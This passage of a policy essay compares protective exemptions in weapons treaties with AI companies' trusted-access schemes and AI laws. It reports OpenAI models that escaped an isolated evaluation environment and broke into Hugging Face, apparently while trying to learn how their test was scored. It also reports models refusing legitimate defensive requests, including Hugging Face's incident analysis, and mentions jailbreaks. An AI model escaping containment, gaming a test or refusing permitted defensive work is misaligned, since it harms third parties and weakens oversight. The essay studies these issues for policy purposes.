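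The most promising use of AI here is analysing purchasing records. Software that compared exports from many countries might have flagged the 42 tonnes of growth medium going to Iraq much earlier than people did. But inspectors proved their case by counting what remained in Iraqi stores, which required them to be in the country. AI could give governments better reasons to ask for a visit, but the Biological Weapons Convention still gives them no right to make one.

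### Four programmes compared

The American projects raise the same question about the protective exemption, although the available evidence indicates that their purpose was defensive.

| Programme | Claimed purpose | Real purpose | What exposed it | What a quantity limit would have shown | What inspection would have shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Civilian biology, with secret defence behind it | Weapons for war | Defectors, then Yeltsin's admission | A clear breach at plants in production, but nothing at empty standby plants | Production lines, if inspectors could enter military sites |
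| Iraq | Feed and insecticide, with limited military research | Weapons for war and deterrence | Import records, then Hussein Kamel's departure | A clear breach once the agent was found | The mismatch in supplies, as it eventually did |
| South Africa | Defence against chemical and biological attack | Mainly assassination and crowd control | Basson's arrest, his papers and public hearings | Very little about the poisons | Research reports and devices that no defence could explain |
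| United States, late 1990s to 2001 | Threat assessment | Threat assessment, as far as is known | Press reports | Nothing, since the amounts were tiny or the microbes harmless | The model bomblet and the unreported chambers |

Officials could explain away anthrax in a military laboratory as a vaccine test only because there was a protective exemption. Soviet and South African officials both claimed that their work was defensive in order to discourage questions.

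A stricter rule, with no protective exemption, can be enforced only if someone detects the violation. Between 1975 and 1991, no foreign government had the right to enter a Soviet laboratory, so the Soviet Union could have broken a stricter rule as easily as it broke the existing one. It would also have kept its civilian cover story. Iraq is the closest case to a test. Resolution 687 had no protective exemption, yet Iraq claimed for almost four years that it had done only limited military research. The resolution never accepted that as an excuse, but the claim failed because inspectors were there to check it.

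The lack of inspection was the main problem in the Soviet case. The South African case is less clear, because inspectors who measured quantities would have missed almost everything. Only people who could read the research reports would have understood the programme, and competent national reviewers might have understood it just as well as foreign ones.

In the American case, by contrast, inspectors could have confirmed that the bomblet existed, that it had no fuse and that the CIA had tested it with harmless microbes. Governments would still have disagreed about whether the convention allows a state to build one for defence. That dispute comes from the exemption itself, and the parties could settle it without inspectors by agreeing on which protective work is permitted.

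## Defensive exemptions in current rules for dangerous AI capabilities

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention never settled how much protective work to permit, and AI developers now face a version of the same question. In 2026 the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic withheld some abilities of their most powerful models from ordinary customers but granted them to selected customers who promised to use them for defence. Such a rule is a defensive exemption. Both companies restrict help with cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. These restrictions are mostly company policy, not law, so the company that sells a model also decides who is exempt.

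Some exemptions let defenders use a dangerous capability, for example to find flaws in their own software before an attacker does. Others let evaluators measure it, since they learn little about what a model can do from a version that refuses. Some laws also exempt whole groups, such as armed forces or scientific researchers, whether or not their work protects anyone.

### Why the companies look at the customer

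OpenAI trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests and runs classifiers, separate programs that look for signs of suspicious activity. Neither method can reliably distinguish defence from attack. Someone who asks a model to find the weak points in a program may want to repair them or to break in, and the request reads the same either way. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges that restrictions had hindered honest security work for this reason. The company responded with trusted access, a scheme that checks who customers are and gives vetted defenders a model with fewer restrictions.

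Anthropic used to block only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company is no longer certain that this is enough, because its newest models can do real scientific work. A skill that helps design gene therapies could also help somebody design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore restricted most biology and chemistry questions in the public version of its model, knowing that this would block many harmless ones.

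A determined attacker may not need an exemption, because users sometimes find "jailbreaks", ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions. Anthropic says that outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding one that worked on everything, but that the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. The company thinks preventing all jailbreaks is probably impossible.

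### Trusted access for defenders

The table shows the main schemes as of late 2026. Daybreak is OpenAI's range of cybersecurity products, and Mythos is the less restricted version of Anthropic's strongest model. In every scheme, the company decides who gets access.

| Scheme | Who may qualify | Records and checks | What stays forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | Individual adults, organisations and governments | Approval does not exempt a customer from data storage | Malicious use, testing without permission, passing access to outsiders |
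| OpenAI's Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | The same, with extra security checks for the strongest cyber model | The same |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations with a research purpose that fits their mission | Customers must report misuse within 24 hours | Any use outside the approved application |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Paying customers, but only vetted organisations for Mythos | For Mythos, 30 days of stored exchanges, with exceptions | Control systems for hacked machines, mass theft of data |
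| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted life scientists | For Mythos, 30 days of stored exchanges | Restricted cyber help, under the plan announced in June |

OpenAI started its cyber scheme as a pilot on 5 February 2026. By mid-April, 17 large organisations had joined, including eight banks or investment firms, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). The company acknowledged that many software developers have no security team on call at night, and it committed $10 million worth of free model use to defensive work. Still, most of the first organisations listed were firms that could already afford good defences.

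In May, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for work such as authorised penetration testing. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the company trained the model mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than the ordinary GPT-5.5. For these customers, the exemption lifted a restriction on an ability the ordinary model largely had already.

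The later Daybreak tiers follow the same pattern but divide access more finely. OpenAI's help page describes Blue as suitable for reviewing code, analysing malicious software and responding to incidents, and Red as suitable for advanced security assessments and research on flaws. Blue customers do not automatically get fewer refusals on the newest models. Even Red customers need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, the strongest specialised model, and must connect from an approved network address. Buying a contract does not guarantee access. After OpenAI approves an organisation, the normal restrictions still apply until an administrator turns on the reduced ones for particular staff or projects.

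OpenAI judges applicants by their identity, the risk, the intended use and their "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor favours companies that protect many others. It also gives OpenAI much discretion, because OpenAI can reject an honest applicant whose work matters only to that applicant.

Under a separate biodefence scheme, described in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI offers selected developers free use of GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model, to build tools such as disease forecasts and early-warning systems. It also gives access to selected US government agencies and allied partners with approved health or biodefence missions. One early user screens orders for synthetic DNA so that suppliers do not unknowingly make dangerous sequences, and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory studies possible treatments for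 biological threats.

Another partner, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, plans to use the model partly for "emerging biothreat characterization". The phrase resembles the name of the American threat-assessment centre whose plans alarmed arms-control specialists in 2004. The laboratory may be planning much milder work, since it lists this use beside treatments and countermeasures. OpenAI promises safety and accountability controls for government partners but does not list them in its announcement.

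The application form for developers, OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, covers biosecurity, access controls and how the team will share its results. OpenAI gives priority to projects with a clear plan for sharing. The terms for ordinary biology research are more specific. Under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, a customer may do only the work described in its approved application. The customer must put someone in charge of overseeing access and dealing with threats from its own staff, and OpenAI may suspend the customer without a refund "in its sole discretion". The terms name no outside body to which a customer could appeal OpenAI's decision.

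### One model in two versions

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. When a Fable user asks about a restricted subject, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. The company says this happens in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, and that in its own tests the safeguards stopped Fable from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks.

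Anthropic first released Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted, to existing members of Project Glasswing, a group of cyber defenders and companies that run important software. For biologists it planned the reverse, lifting the restrictions on biology and chemistry and keeping those on cyberattacks.

Anthropic keeps all exchanges with models of this class for 30 days, including those of ordinary Fable users. It says it needs them to detect attacks spread over many requests, each of which may look harmless. It logs each time an employee views the data and promises not to train new models on it. Security firms still have reason to dislike this policy, because their work may include clients' passwords or descriptions of unpatched flaws.

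Anthropic has since made some concessions on data retention. Its earlier help page, *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, said that the Cyber Verification Program required data retention. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, as it stood in late November, describes a new arrangement that automatically monitors data kept in the customer's own systems. Until that is ready, some customers in the program who already had an agreement to store nothing may keep it. Anthropic may therefore temporarily have no record of what some users of its least restricted model have asked, while it stores the questions of many ordinary users.

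Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) records that on 6 October the program moved from one level of access to three. An approval email that a customer posted online, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), limits approval to the uses described in the application and warns that Anthropic monitors what the customer does. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw the approval if the work strays from those uses.

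### Evaluators and the attack on Hugging Face

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous. If the model refuses, the evaluator learns that its restrictions work but not what the model could do if someone got around them. Evaluators therefore ask for a version with reduced restrictions, for much the same reason that a mask designer wants to test masks against the real agent. In April OpenAI gave one of its permissive cyber models to two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, to test its abilities and safeguards.

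Developers also exempt their own staff, and in July 2026 this led to an attack. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal data and several passwords and keys, but that the company found no sign that the intruder had altered its public models or data.

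Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible. OpenAI (2026) explains that staff had been testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full ability, staff had reduced their tendency to refuse and switched off the classifiers that protect OpenAI's public products. The test ran in an isolated environment without direct access to the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software around them, got out, and broke into Hugging Face. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

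OpenAI at first concluded that the models were looking for the answers to the test. METR, an independent evaluation group that investigated with OpenAI's cooperation, reported in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. On either account, OpenAI ran the evaluation for a sincere protective purpose, and the damage came from a failure to contain it. In the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, by contrast, officials lied about the purpose. Checking OpenAI's motives more carefully would not have prevented the attack, but a stronger barrier between the test and the internet might have.

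OpenAI then tightened its controls, which slowed its research somewhat, and deactivated the prototype. In October the American evaluation centre and two security agencies issued ten practices for incidents during training and testing. They advise developers to watch for unexpected activity, to confirm containment before an agent resumes work, and to notify the government. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes all ten as voluntary.

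### When the defenders' models refused

Hugging Face had trouble getting help from AI during the same attack. Its staff wanted to reconstruct the intruder's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events, and first tried leading models hosted by other companies. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack material, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face says the safeguards could not distinguish "an incident responder from an attacker".

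The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. They finished an analysis in hours that they say would usually take days. Running the model themselves also kept the attacker's data, including the passwords in it, inside the company.

This is Hugging Face's own account, and it does not name the companies whose models refused. The firm hosts open-weight models, so it has an interest in promoting them. But its explanation agrees with what OpenAI said in February about how restrictions affect legitimate work. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted-access scheme only after the attack, which suggests that the firm had no exemption from OpenAI when it needed one. Even an exemption might not have been enough, because OpenAI warns that some safeguards can still block approved customers.

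Hugging Face advised defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack. It did not conclude that developers should drop their safeguards. The advice is sensible for a technology company, but a small hospital may have neither the computers nor the staff to follow it. An exemption that takes days to obtain is of little use to such a defender once an attack has started.

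### The American executive order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which developers may give the government early access to powerful models. The order says it does not create any compulsory licence or approval. The American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reports that Trump had declined to sign a similar order less than two weeks before. The main change was cutting the early access period from 90 days to 30.

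The first step is a classified test of a model's cyber abilities. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the director of the National Security Agency, the electronic intelligence and security agency, decides which models are "covered". A developer may then give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before it goes to other "trusted partners", whom developers and officials may choose together. The order also directs federal agencies to help operators of essential services, including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, obtain AI tools for defence.

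Under the order, officials first evaluate what the model can do, and selected partners can then use it for defence, repairing their systems before the public gets it. The order did not settle how to select those partners. Davis Wright Tremaine also points out that a secret threshold lets officials widen or narrow their review without telling anyone.

The administration completed the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A coalition from the political left and right asked for its release. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, while the large companies had read the rules. If the framework favours those companies, their smaller rivals cannot easily show it, because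 they do not know what it contains.

The government had already shown that it could do more than ask for early access. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, it used an export-control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The suspension cut off the cyber defenders in Project Glasswing as well as the public. Officials later allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. In September its successor was still available only to certain organisations in the United States, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). A European hospital could therefore be refused access because of its nationality, even though its purpose is defensive and it may face the same attackers as an American one.

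Federal policy remained largely voluntary at the end of October. On 29 September six technology companies signed a one-page accord with the White House, promising internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside auditors, and a board committee to review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement. Outside auditors could in principle examine a company's trusted-access scheme, but the published summaries of the accord do not mention such schemes. On 4 October Trump also created a federal task force, which is to report within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

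### Exclusions in the EU AI Act and a draft treaty

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding law and requires the companies behind the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks to the public. Article 2 excludes several activities from the Act, but none of these exclusions depends on whether the work is protective.

The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether by government bodies or private contractors. The exclusion covers attack as well as defence, so an army that builds a system to break into foreign computers doesn't need to claim a protective purpose to qualify. If somebody also uses the system for civilian purposes, the Act applies to that use. The Chemical Weapons Convention takes nearly the opposite approach, since a defence ministry that makes nerve agent to test masks must declare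 its work and admit inspectors.

The Act also excludes systems and models that exist solely for scientific research and development. It separately excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. These provisions let a university experiment without preparing the paperwork required for a commercial product. But a model can do harm before anyone sells it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. A lawyer could argue that the exclusions cover a prototype like the one in that attack, which its developer never meant to release.

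In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, published a much stricter draft treaty, which no government has adopted. It would ban training AI models above a fixed amount of computation and forbid some research that could make models more powerful. A government or company that wanted an exemption would have to persuade an international body, which could authorise exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and could supervise training runs above the limit. The draft does not include cyberdefence or biodefence among its examples, but the body could add other fields that it considers safe.

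## What the treaty record implies for AI exemptions

Researchers who compare weapons treaties with AI have mostly asked how governments could verify a limit and said less about who should be exempt from it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) draws lessons for AI from five security arrangements, including the biological and chemical conventions. It concludes that any AI agreement will need strong verification, and attributes the Biological Weapons Convention's failure to detect Biopreparat to its lack of inspections and reliance on self-reporting. That explanation is sound, but it leaves out the convention's exemptions, which allowed a laboratory full of dangerous microbes to pass as lawful.

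### The argument by analogy

The history of the protective exemptions suggests an argument about AI in five steps:

1. Defenders need the dangerous capability.
2. The content of their work does not reveal its purpose.
3. A rule that exempts them must therefore turn on purpose.
4. Only outsiders with access can check a claimed purpose.
5. An exemption without such access can therefore become cover.

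This argument is an inference from the weapons programmes, and Wasil and colleagues do not make it. Some of its steps apply to AI better than others.

Defenders' need for the capability is at least as clear in computer security as in biodefence, because they have to find flaws before attackers do. But the need varies by task. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 requests that students made to AI models while defending live computer systems in an American competition. The models refused about 44 per cent of requests for help making a system harder to break into and 34 per cent of those about analysing malicious software, but none of those about reading activity logs. Defenders who only read logs therefore need no exemption. The same is probably true of some defenders in biology, such as a company that screens DNA orders, which needs to recognise a dangerous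 sequence but not to design one.

The study also supports the claim that content does not reveal purpose. The models refused 30.5 per cent of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2 per cent of the rest. They refused 21.8 per cent of requests from students who said they were authorised, against 11.6 per cent from those who did not. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to treat such statements as a warning sign because attackers make them too. The models dated from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently. The study also included no requests from attackers and looked only at single exchanges. Over several weeks, a developer could see whether a customer was working on one client's network or on those of many strangers, which is much better evidence of purpose than any single question.

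An AI rule need not depend on purpose, because lawmakers can regulate something easier to measure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a direct ban on dangerous AI impractical for now, since people understand the dangers poorly, and proposes checking for large training runs instead. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), by contrast, argues that rules should depend on a system's intended use and foreseeable effects, whatever hardware produced it, which is close to the general-purpose criterion. AI rules could combine the two approaches, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

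A government could also avoid judging purposes by keeping a capability from everyone. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that some dangerous abilities may emerge as models improve in general, so developers would have to suppress them deliberately. It also warns that broad limits might stop AI from helping with useful science.

The claim that only outsiders with access can check a purpose is too strong, but it is more defensible if limited to routine checks. Defectors exposed the Soviet programme, and a drugs arrest led investigators to the South African one. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to verify a ban on certain AI research and expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against secret projects. But these methods depend on somebody talking or making a mistake, which took more than a decade in the Soviet case.

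The treaty record still supports a weaker form of the conclusion, that an exemption nobody routinely checks can serve as cover for years, though perhaps not for ever. For AI this is still a prediction. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a genuine test that staff had failed to contain. The Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast-Lane* (2026) mentions another case, in which unauthorised users reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos through a contractor's systems. Weak security is enough to explain both failures, without supposing that anyone falsely claimed a defensive purpose.

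### How AI models differ from agents

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has the files containing them can run the model on suitable computers, so it matters a great deal where those files are kept. The comparison in the table is an inference from the treaty record and the access schemes.

| | Agent in a laboratory | Model on the developer's servers | Model on the user's own computers |
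|---|---|---|---|
| Making more | Microbes multiply, but chemicals need a plant | The developer controls the copies unless someone steals one | Anyone with the weights can copy them |
| Record of use | The laboratory's own notes | The developer's logs | The user's own logs, if any |
| Who grants the exemption | Usually the state that runs the laboratory | The developer, sometimes under government pressure | Nobody, once the weights are public |
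| Ending the exemption | The owner destroys the stock | The developer closes the account | Nobody can be sure of recovering every copy |

A cap on quantity has no direct counterpart for model weights, because anyone with one copy can easily make more. In this respect AI is closer to biology than to chemistry, since a small biological sample can also be grown into a large stock. Computing power is easier to limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10²². The treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a powerful AI chip, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

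Such limits apply mainly to making new models, but a defensive exemption usually concerns the use of an existing one. Scher and colleagues accept that verifying that nobody is creating a new AI is much easier than verifying that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous work.

For monitoring, AI's main advantage over the laboratory is that a developer that runs the model can see every request and answer in its logs, which is more than inspectors ever saw in Iraq. But defenders have good reasons to object to being monitored, and *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a study of how developers could favour defenders over attackers, warns that competing developers may be tempted to attract customers by monitoring them less. Koblentz described a similar problem in biology, where the safeguards that honest states demand to protect their secrets make it easier for dishonest ones to hide. Encryption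 methods that let a developer analyse patterns of use without reading the content might ease the conflict between monitoring and confidentiality.

Trusted access also separates the gatekeeper from the user. Under the biological treaty, a government judges its own laboratories, while a trusted-access customer has to convince a separate company that can cut it off the same day. This is an improvement, but the company sells the product it restricts and may compete with some applicants. *Asymmetry by Design* therefore suggests that an independent body could vet applicants. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, add that developers lack governments' secret intelligence about threats. The separation also disappears when developers lift restrictions for their own staff.

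A software repair can reach millions of computers within days, while a new vaccine takes years to develop. A short period of privileged access can therefore help defenders a lot. The advantage is smaller for hospitals and power companies, which matter a great deal but cannot keep stopping their systems to install repairs. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt warn that finding flaws faster may even help attackers if these operators cannot keep up. The advantage also does not extend to biology, because a vaccine designed with an AI model's help still needs to be tested in people.

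### Five treaty features applied to AI

The AI equivalent of the Chemical Weapons Convention's single small-scale facility would be one guarded site where approved staff use an unrestricted model. *Asymmetry by Design* describes a similar arrangement for the most dangerous capabilities, in which a government or developer keeps sole access to the model and tests other organisations' defences for them. A power company, for example, would receive a list of its weaknesses without getting access to the model. One site is easier to guard and inspect than a hundred, but it would attract thieves, and organisations would have to wait their turn. Hugging Face needed help within hours, so such a site would suit planned testing better than emergencies. Restricting a capability to one site would also be pointless if people can already download it.

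An AI exemption could limit the number of approved users, the length of their access, or their daily use of the model. Like the one-tonne ceiling, these limits would constrain large operations more than small ones. A daily limit might prevent a customer from searching thousands of companies' networks for flaws, but an attacker with one target may need very little computing. Reviewers could still check whether a customer's limit fits its stated purpose, since a firm that says it is testing one client's software should not need the capacity to test software for a thousand.

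A developer's yearly declaration could state how many customers it had exempted and for what purposes, how many it had rejected or removed, and what had gone wrong. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) borrows from the chemical treaty in proposing declarations for data centres, quotas on chip production and a body like the OPCW. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that full declarations of computer use would contain developers' most valuable secrets, including model weights, but a report on exemptions could leave those out.

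Annual reporting is also slow for AI. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt cite a British government estimate that AI's cyber capabilities double every four months, which would mean an eightfold increase between one report and the next. Declaring work in advance, as states must for Schedule 1 production, would therefore help more. Scher proposes that high-risk organisations register research plans before starting work, which would make it harder for anyone caught doing unregistered work to claim a misunderstanding. But declarations have to be checked. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers turn to norms and confidence-building measures where formal verification looks unworkable. The Soviet Union's false biodefence reports show how little such measures can achieve alone.

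AI rules could exclude a category of finished tools from every exemption, as the biological treaty does with weapons. The obvious candidate is a system that a customer has built to break into other people's computers without their permission. AI rules have an advantage over the treaties here, because the owner of a computer can consent to a test. A reviewer can distinguish an authorized test from a break-in that uses the same program by asking for a signed agreement with the company whose network it enters. The CIA had no comparable document for its model bomblet. However, consent does not settle what a defender may build and keep for later tests, and armed forces would probably refuse to accept the category.

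Of the five features, independent review seems the most useful for AI. A counterpart to Canada's committee of outside scientists would read applications, inspect samples of the logs, and ask whether the work had led to any defence. Scher suggests full-time auditors inside high-risk AI organisations and cites the inspectors the US nuclear regulator has stationed at power plants since 1978.

Reviewers would also need rights. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence research institute RUSI, identifies the central questions about access as who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and how a rejected applicant can appeal. It contrasts the secret threshold in the American executive order with the EU's AI Act, which gives officials published powers to demand information, evaluate models and appoint independent experts. But the code of practice that accompanies the Act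 does not define the "appropriate access" that developers should give evaluators.

Reviewers would find secret government work the hardest to assess. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military data centres, and relies more on technical monitoring there. Governments may not sign without this concession, but it would weaken inspection at the kind of site that Russia kept closed.

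### A laboratory that studies attacks on power grids

Suppose an American national laboratory asks a developer for a model without cyber restrictions. It wants to learn how an attacker could cut off a city's electricity, and it will test its findings on a copy of a grid's control system that is not connected to the real one. The request is plausible, since the Foundation for American Innovation names the Department of Energy's laboratories among the possible first recipients of early access, and Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the laboratories to help build defences for essential services. The analysis of the request that follows is an inference from the treaty record.

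The laboratory should first have to show that it needs the exemption, perhaps by listing tasks that the ordinary model refused. "To protect the grid" would be too broad a purpose to justify anything in particular. A better application would name the types of equipment, the staff and the end date, much as Article I requires a justification for the type and quantity of an agent.

The next problem is where to run the model. If it stays on the developer's servers, its logs will fill with unrepaired flaws in the national grid, and the laboratory will reasonably object. If the laboratory runs it on its own secure computers, the developer can no longer see what the staff are doing and has to trust them with the weights. One solution is to keep the logs at the laboratory and have reviewers from another agency read them. The reviewers should have security clearances, understand power systems, and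 not report to the officials who want the research.

The reviewers then have to decide how far the work may go. Demonstrating a flaw on the copied system resembles a challenge test. A finished tool that could shut down a foreign grid resembles a munition, and the exemption should not cover it. Many projects would fall between the two. For example, the staff might want the tool to stay hidden from the grid's operators, to learn whether the alarms would detect a skilled attacker, but an attacker would want the same feature. The bomblet dispute raised the same problem. A sensible rule would let the staff test one feature at a time without assembling a tool that works outside the laboratory.

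The best evidence of a laboratory's purpose may be what it does with the flaws it finds. A laboratory that reports them to manufacturers and helps power companies repair them is behaving like a defender. If it tells only a military hacking unit, the protective label has become a cover for offensive work, even if the scientists were sincere. Unrepaired flaws would not prove bad faith, since some equipment is hard to update, but the reviewers could ask who was warned and when.

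With these conditions, the developer should probably approve the request. Foreign governments would still have little reason to feel reassured, because they would see a laboratory in a rival state obtaining a powerful means of attack, with only that state's officials to vouch for it. If a Chinese or Russian laboratory made the same request to a company in its own country, American officials would be unlikely to accept the explanation.

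### How narrow the exemptions should be

The case for narrow exemptions rests on the record of abuse in the Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa. A mistake could also be harder to reverse with AI, because a developer cannot recall leaked weights. That is a reason for great caution in handing over the weights themselves, but a weaker reason to restrict access through the developer's servers, where the developer can watch the work and stop it. Narrow wording is also not enough by itself, as Iraq's denials under Resolution 687 showed.

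The opposing view is that narrow exemptions mainly hurt defenders. Campbell and colleagues argue that attackers can choose tools without safeguards, while defenders in ordinary organisations have to use models that refuse requests. *Asymmetry by Design* warns that keeping powerful models from all defenders could leave organisations increasingly exposed as attackers obtain similar models elsewhere. That may happen soon, since Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt cite estimates that Chinese models are three to seven months behind American ones. The Foundation for American Innovation wants a permanent fast track for government defenders and opposes a strict licensing system.

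This argument is strong for cybersecurity, where a few months' lead is enough to repair many flaws. It is much weaker for biology, where the same lead would cover only a small part of the time needed to develop a vaccine. A single policy for all dangerous capabilities would therefore be a mistake. Defenders also need money as well as access. According to Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, so a small hospital with permission to use it might be unable to afford it.

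Others doubt that weapons treaties offer much guidance for AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes chemical and biological weapons as partly separable from civilian work and observable through their facilities, and says neither is true of AI. It concludes that limits on military AI would be impossible to verify. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies a theory by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, in which the prospects for arms control depend on how easily outsiders can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and how widely a society relies on it. By both measures, it finds arms control for AI in general unlikely to succeed. It considers a treaty confined to superintelligence more promising, because states might accept some loss of secrecy to avoid so great a danger.

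The contrast in *The Tragedy of Productivity* makes biological inspection look easier than it was in Iraq. Koblentz calls the capabilities for biological attack and defence "virtually identical". *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) seems closer to the truth in grouping digital and biological items together as far harder to account for than nuclear material. The biological treaty is therefore worth studying because attack and defence are hard to tell apart, though that difficulty gives little reason for optimism.

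The treaties bind states, while most AI exemptions today cover a company's customers. The Soviet Union hid its laboratories from governments that had no right to enter them, but a customer who misuses a hosted model has to hide the misuse from the company that runs it. The treaty record is therefore a poor guide to exemptions for an ordinary security firm with a monitored account, but a much better one to exemptions for a government that runs an unrestricted model on its own computers, where the developer has no logs and foreign inspectors have no right of entry.
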